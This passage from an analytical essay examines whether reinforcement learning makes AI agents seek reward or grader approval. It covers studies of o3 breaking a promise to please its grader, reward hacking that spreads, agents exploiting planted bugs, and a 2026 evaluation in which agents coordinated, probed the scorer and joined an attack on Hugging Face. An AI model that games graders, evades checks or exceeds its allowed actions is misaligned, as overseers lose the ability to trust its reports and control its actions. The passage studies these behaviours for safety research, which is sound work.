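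Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. Training also selects for pursuing whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as strongly as agents that seek reward.

Turner limited the argument to policy gradient methods and had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. This gap matters because a language model already has a concept of reward. Turner later accepted that thoughts about reward could therefore be present from the start and be strengthened by training, but still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce an agent that mainly pursues reward. The writer Gwern disagreed more broadly and, according to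 *When is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Approval is a harder case for Turner's argument than the robot's button. An agent that has to justify each step to a reviewer will often be thinking about the reviewer when it earns a high rating, so training can strengthen those thoughts directly.

Christiano hoped for a third kind of agent, whose internal calculations also follow what the overseer would approve of, so it doesn't look for rating errors. A creature of habit in Turner's sense might not look for them either, but it would still repeat any overrated action that training had made a habit.

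| Expectation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Ngo and Shah: myopic training need not produce myopic thinking | An agent trained only on single-step scores gives up some approval now for a later benefit |
| Byrnes: private deliberation builds planning and knowledge of the auditor | Agents that deliberated longer in training plan further ahead and predict auditors better, even in tasks without audits |
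| Turner: reward shapes habits without becoming the goal | The agent learns that the overseer now rewards something else, and carries on as before |
| Christiano: an internally approval-directed agent leaves rating errors alone | The agent knows of an error that would raise its score and does not use it |

Several of these could be true of one model in different kinds of work.

### Long-range selection from myopic updates

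A motive can also enter through a part of the training process that nobody thinks of as a reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that change the conditions they will face later. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it did not exist. In one of their tests, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and earns these rewards:

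| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner with a discount factor of 0 should still learn to defect, and ordinary policy gradient learners almost always did.

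The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes several learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates remained fully myopic, and the method compared learners only on their reward at the last step of each interval, yet learners in large populations often cooperated.

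This follows from the reward table, under which a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 per step and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Each learner's own updates push it towards defecting, but the comparison between learners favours those benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. This happened even when the interval was a single step, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step.

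Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, failed the test without any population. With a discount factor of 0, it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly saw a reward of 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, which hid the immediate advantage of defecting. So setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

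The same thing could happen to an agent trained with MONA. Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of the billing agent and each week keeps the copies whose finished projects pass the most tests. A copy that happens to shorten test suites early on will do well, and the developer will copy it. This weekly selection rewards the early shortening for the later passes, even though no training update does.

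Developers already do something like this when they test several versions of a model and release the best. The selection pressure from this is probably much weaker, since developers make only a few such choices, compared with a very large number of training updates. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more likely.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner benefits from its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, though it still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every step.

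The remedy did not work in a simulated news service, where showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic and readers who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training produced recommenders that predicted clicks better but also sped up changes in the readers' interests and in the mix of readers. This speedup appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weak learners might pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

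The agent in the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, so these experiments provide little evidence about how strong the effect would be in a language model. But they show that a developer who wants myopic training has to check every stage that chooses between models, as well as the formula for crediting steps.

### Does the model follow the grader or the developer?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI came close to running the test that would distinguish the habits Turner describes from a wish for approval. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Telling a model what the grader likes doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognised it and wrote code in the style users preferred.

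The researchers used an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

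| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would have produced the same rate in both columns, and loyalty to the leadership a higher rate in the second. The late version instead did what it believed the grader rewarded, and its reasoning often made this choice explicit. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it gave up the finished task 91% of the time, which meets that definition in this one environment.

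The same tendency appeared in minor coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty.

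This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to value its grader's approval, but it doesn't show whether the model values approval as an end or as a means to something else. The researchers' definition deliberately covers both. The second possibility matters for MONA because an agent that seeks approval to protect another goal will take the highest-scoring step every time, so single-step updates will never correct it.

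### When a learned hack spreads

Training a model to cheat on tests seems to increase its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing the models' beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that training on overt reward hacking made a model more likely to misbehave on prompts unlike those it had trained on. They interpret this as the model learning to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions to match what the reward favours. If the instructions allow the hack, using it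 no longer teaches the model to disregard instructions.

A model that learns to hack in one setting does not always do so in others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* mentions an Anthropic model that seeks hacks when it is programming but behaves well in chat. This is more like having several drives that depend on context than a single desire for reward.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted detectable hacks in 21 text games and found similar unevenness. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of its runs but tried to alter them in only 5.7%. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden solution file but exploited planted bugs in 40% of its runs. Some of this unevenness may reflect how easy each hack was to find, and a weak model can trigger a bug by accident.

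In the same study, three models played the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row, remembering their earlier games, and could find the answer in a hidden file. They often played several games before first using the file. After that, they almost always used it again, and Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive".

That word suggests more than the experiment shows. The models received no training between games, so the first hack can't have changed their motives in any lasting way. A model that has found the file can also find it again more easily, and the runs with one hack may be those in which the model was more prone to cheating. Most likely, the model uses its record of the earlier games to repeat what worked.

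Even so, this is a risk for long tasks under step-by-step approval. If the overseer approves the special case for customer 1042 at step three, the agent can read that approval in its record at step nine and add another special case for customer 2117. Crediting each step separately does not prevent this, because the agent did not add the first special case to prepare for the second. Rejecting the first special case might therefore prevent many others.

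### The agents that studied their scorer

The largest known case of agents pursuing a score took place in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks.

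*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had reached their answers legitimately, and wanted to get past that check. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

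These agents searched for the judge's weaknesses, which is the behaviour Christiano hoped to avoid. Their behaviour also shows why motives matter in addition to incentives. An evaluation score does not normally change the model, so the agents pursued a high score when there was probably no training reward to gain.

Wanting a high score does not explain all of the agents' behavior. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. Agents that believed they had already disqualified themselves had less to lose, which may explain part of this. The rest of the behavior looks more like commitment to a shared project than each agent seeking its own reward.

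The evidence for motives comes largely from what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which can be incomplete. To examine about 1,300 very long records, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not investigate the earlier training of the agents they studied, so they can't show which rewards, if any, produced the interest in the scorer.

### From outcome scores to approved steps

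These models mostly learned or worked on tasks where the score depended on the result. With step-by-step approval, an overseer who rates every action can reject the first attempt to study the scorer, so training would make such attempts rarer instead of rewarding their success. But the agent would also be rated at every step, so a 200-step task would give it 200 chances to raise its score by better predicting what the overseer likes.

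The evidence makes it fairly likely that a capable language model trained hard on approval would learn to track its overseer, at least in work that resembles its training. The evidence that such a model would plan across many steps to win approval is much weaker, because MONA would not reward such planning and none of these studies used MONA. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied sided with the grader in a single choice, which does not show that it would spend ten steps working toward a better verdict.

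No published study seems to have tested this directly, although a method for doing so exists. A developer could train one agent with MONA and another on summed approval, then give copies of each agent opposite beliefs about what the overseer likes. If both agents changed their behaviour equally, MONA's myopic credit would have done nothing to prevent approval-seeking. A second test could offer each agent a step that scores slightly worse now but makes every later step easier to get approved. An agent trained on summed approval should often take it. If the MONA agent also took it, in a setting unlike its training, it would still be seeking future approval even though its training had removed the incentive to do so.
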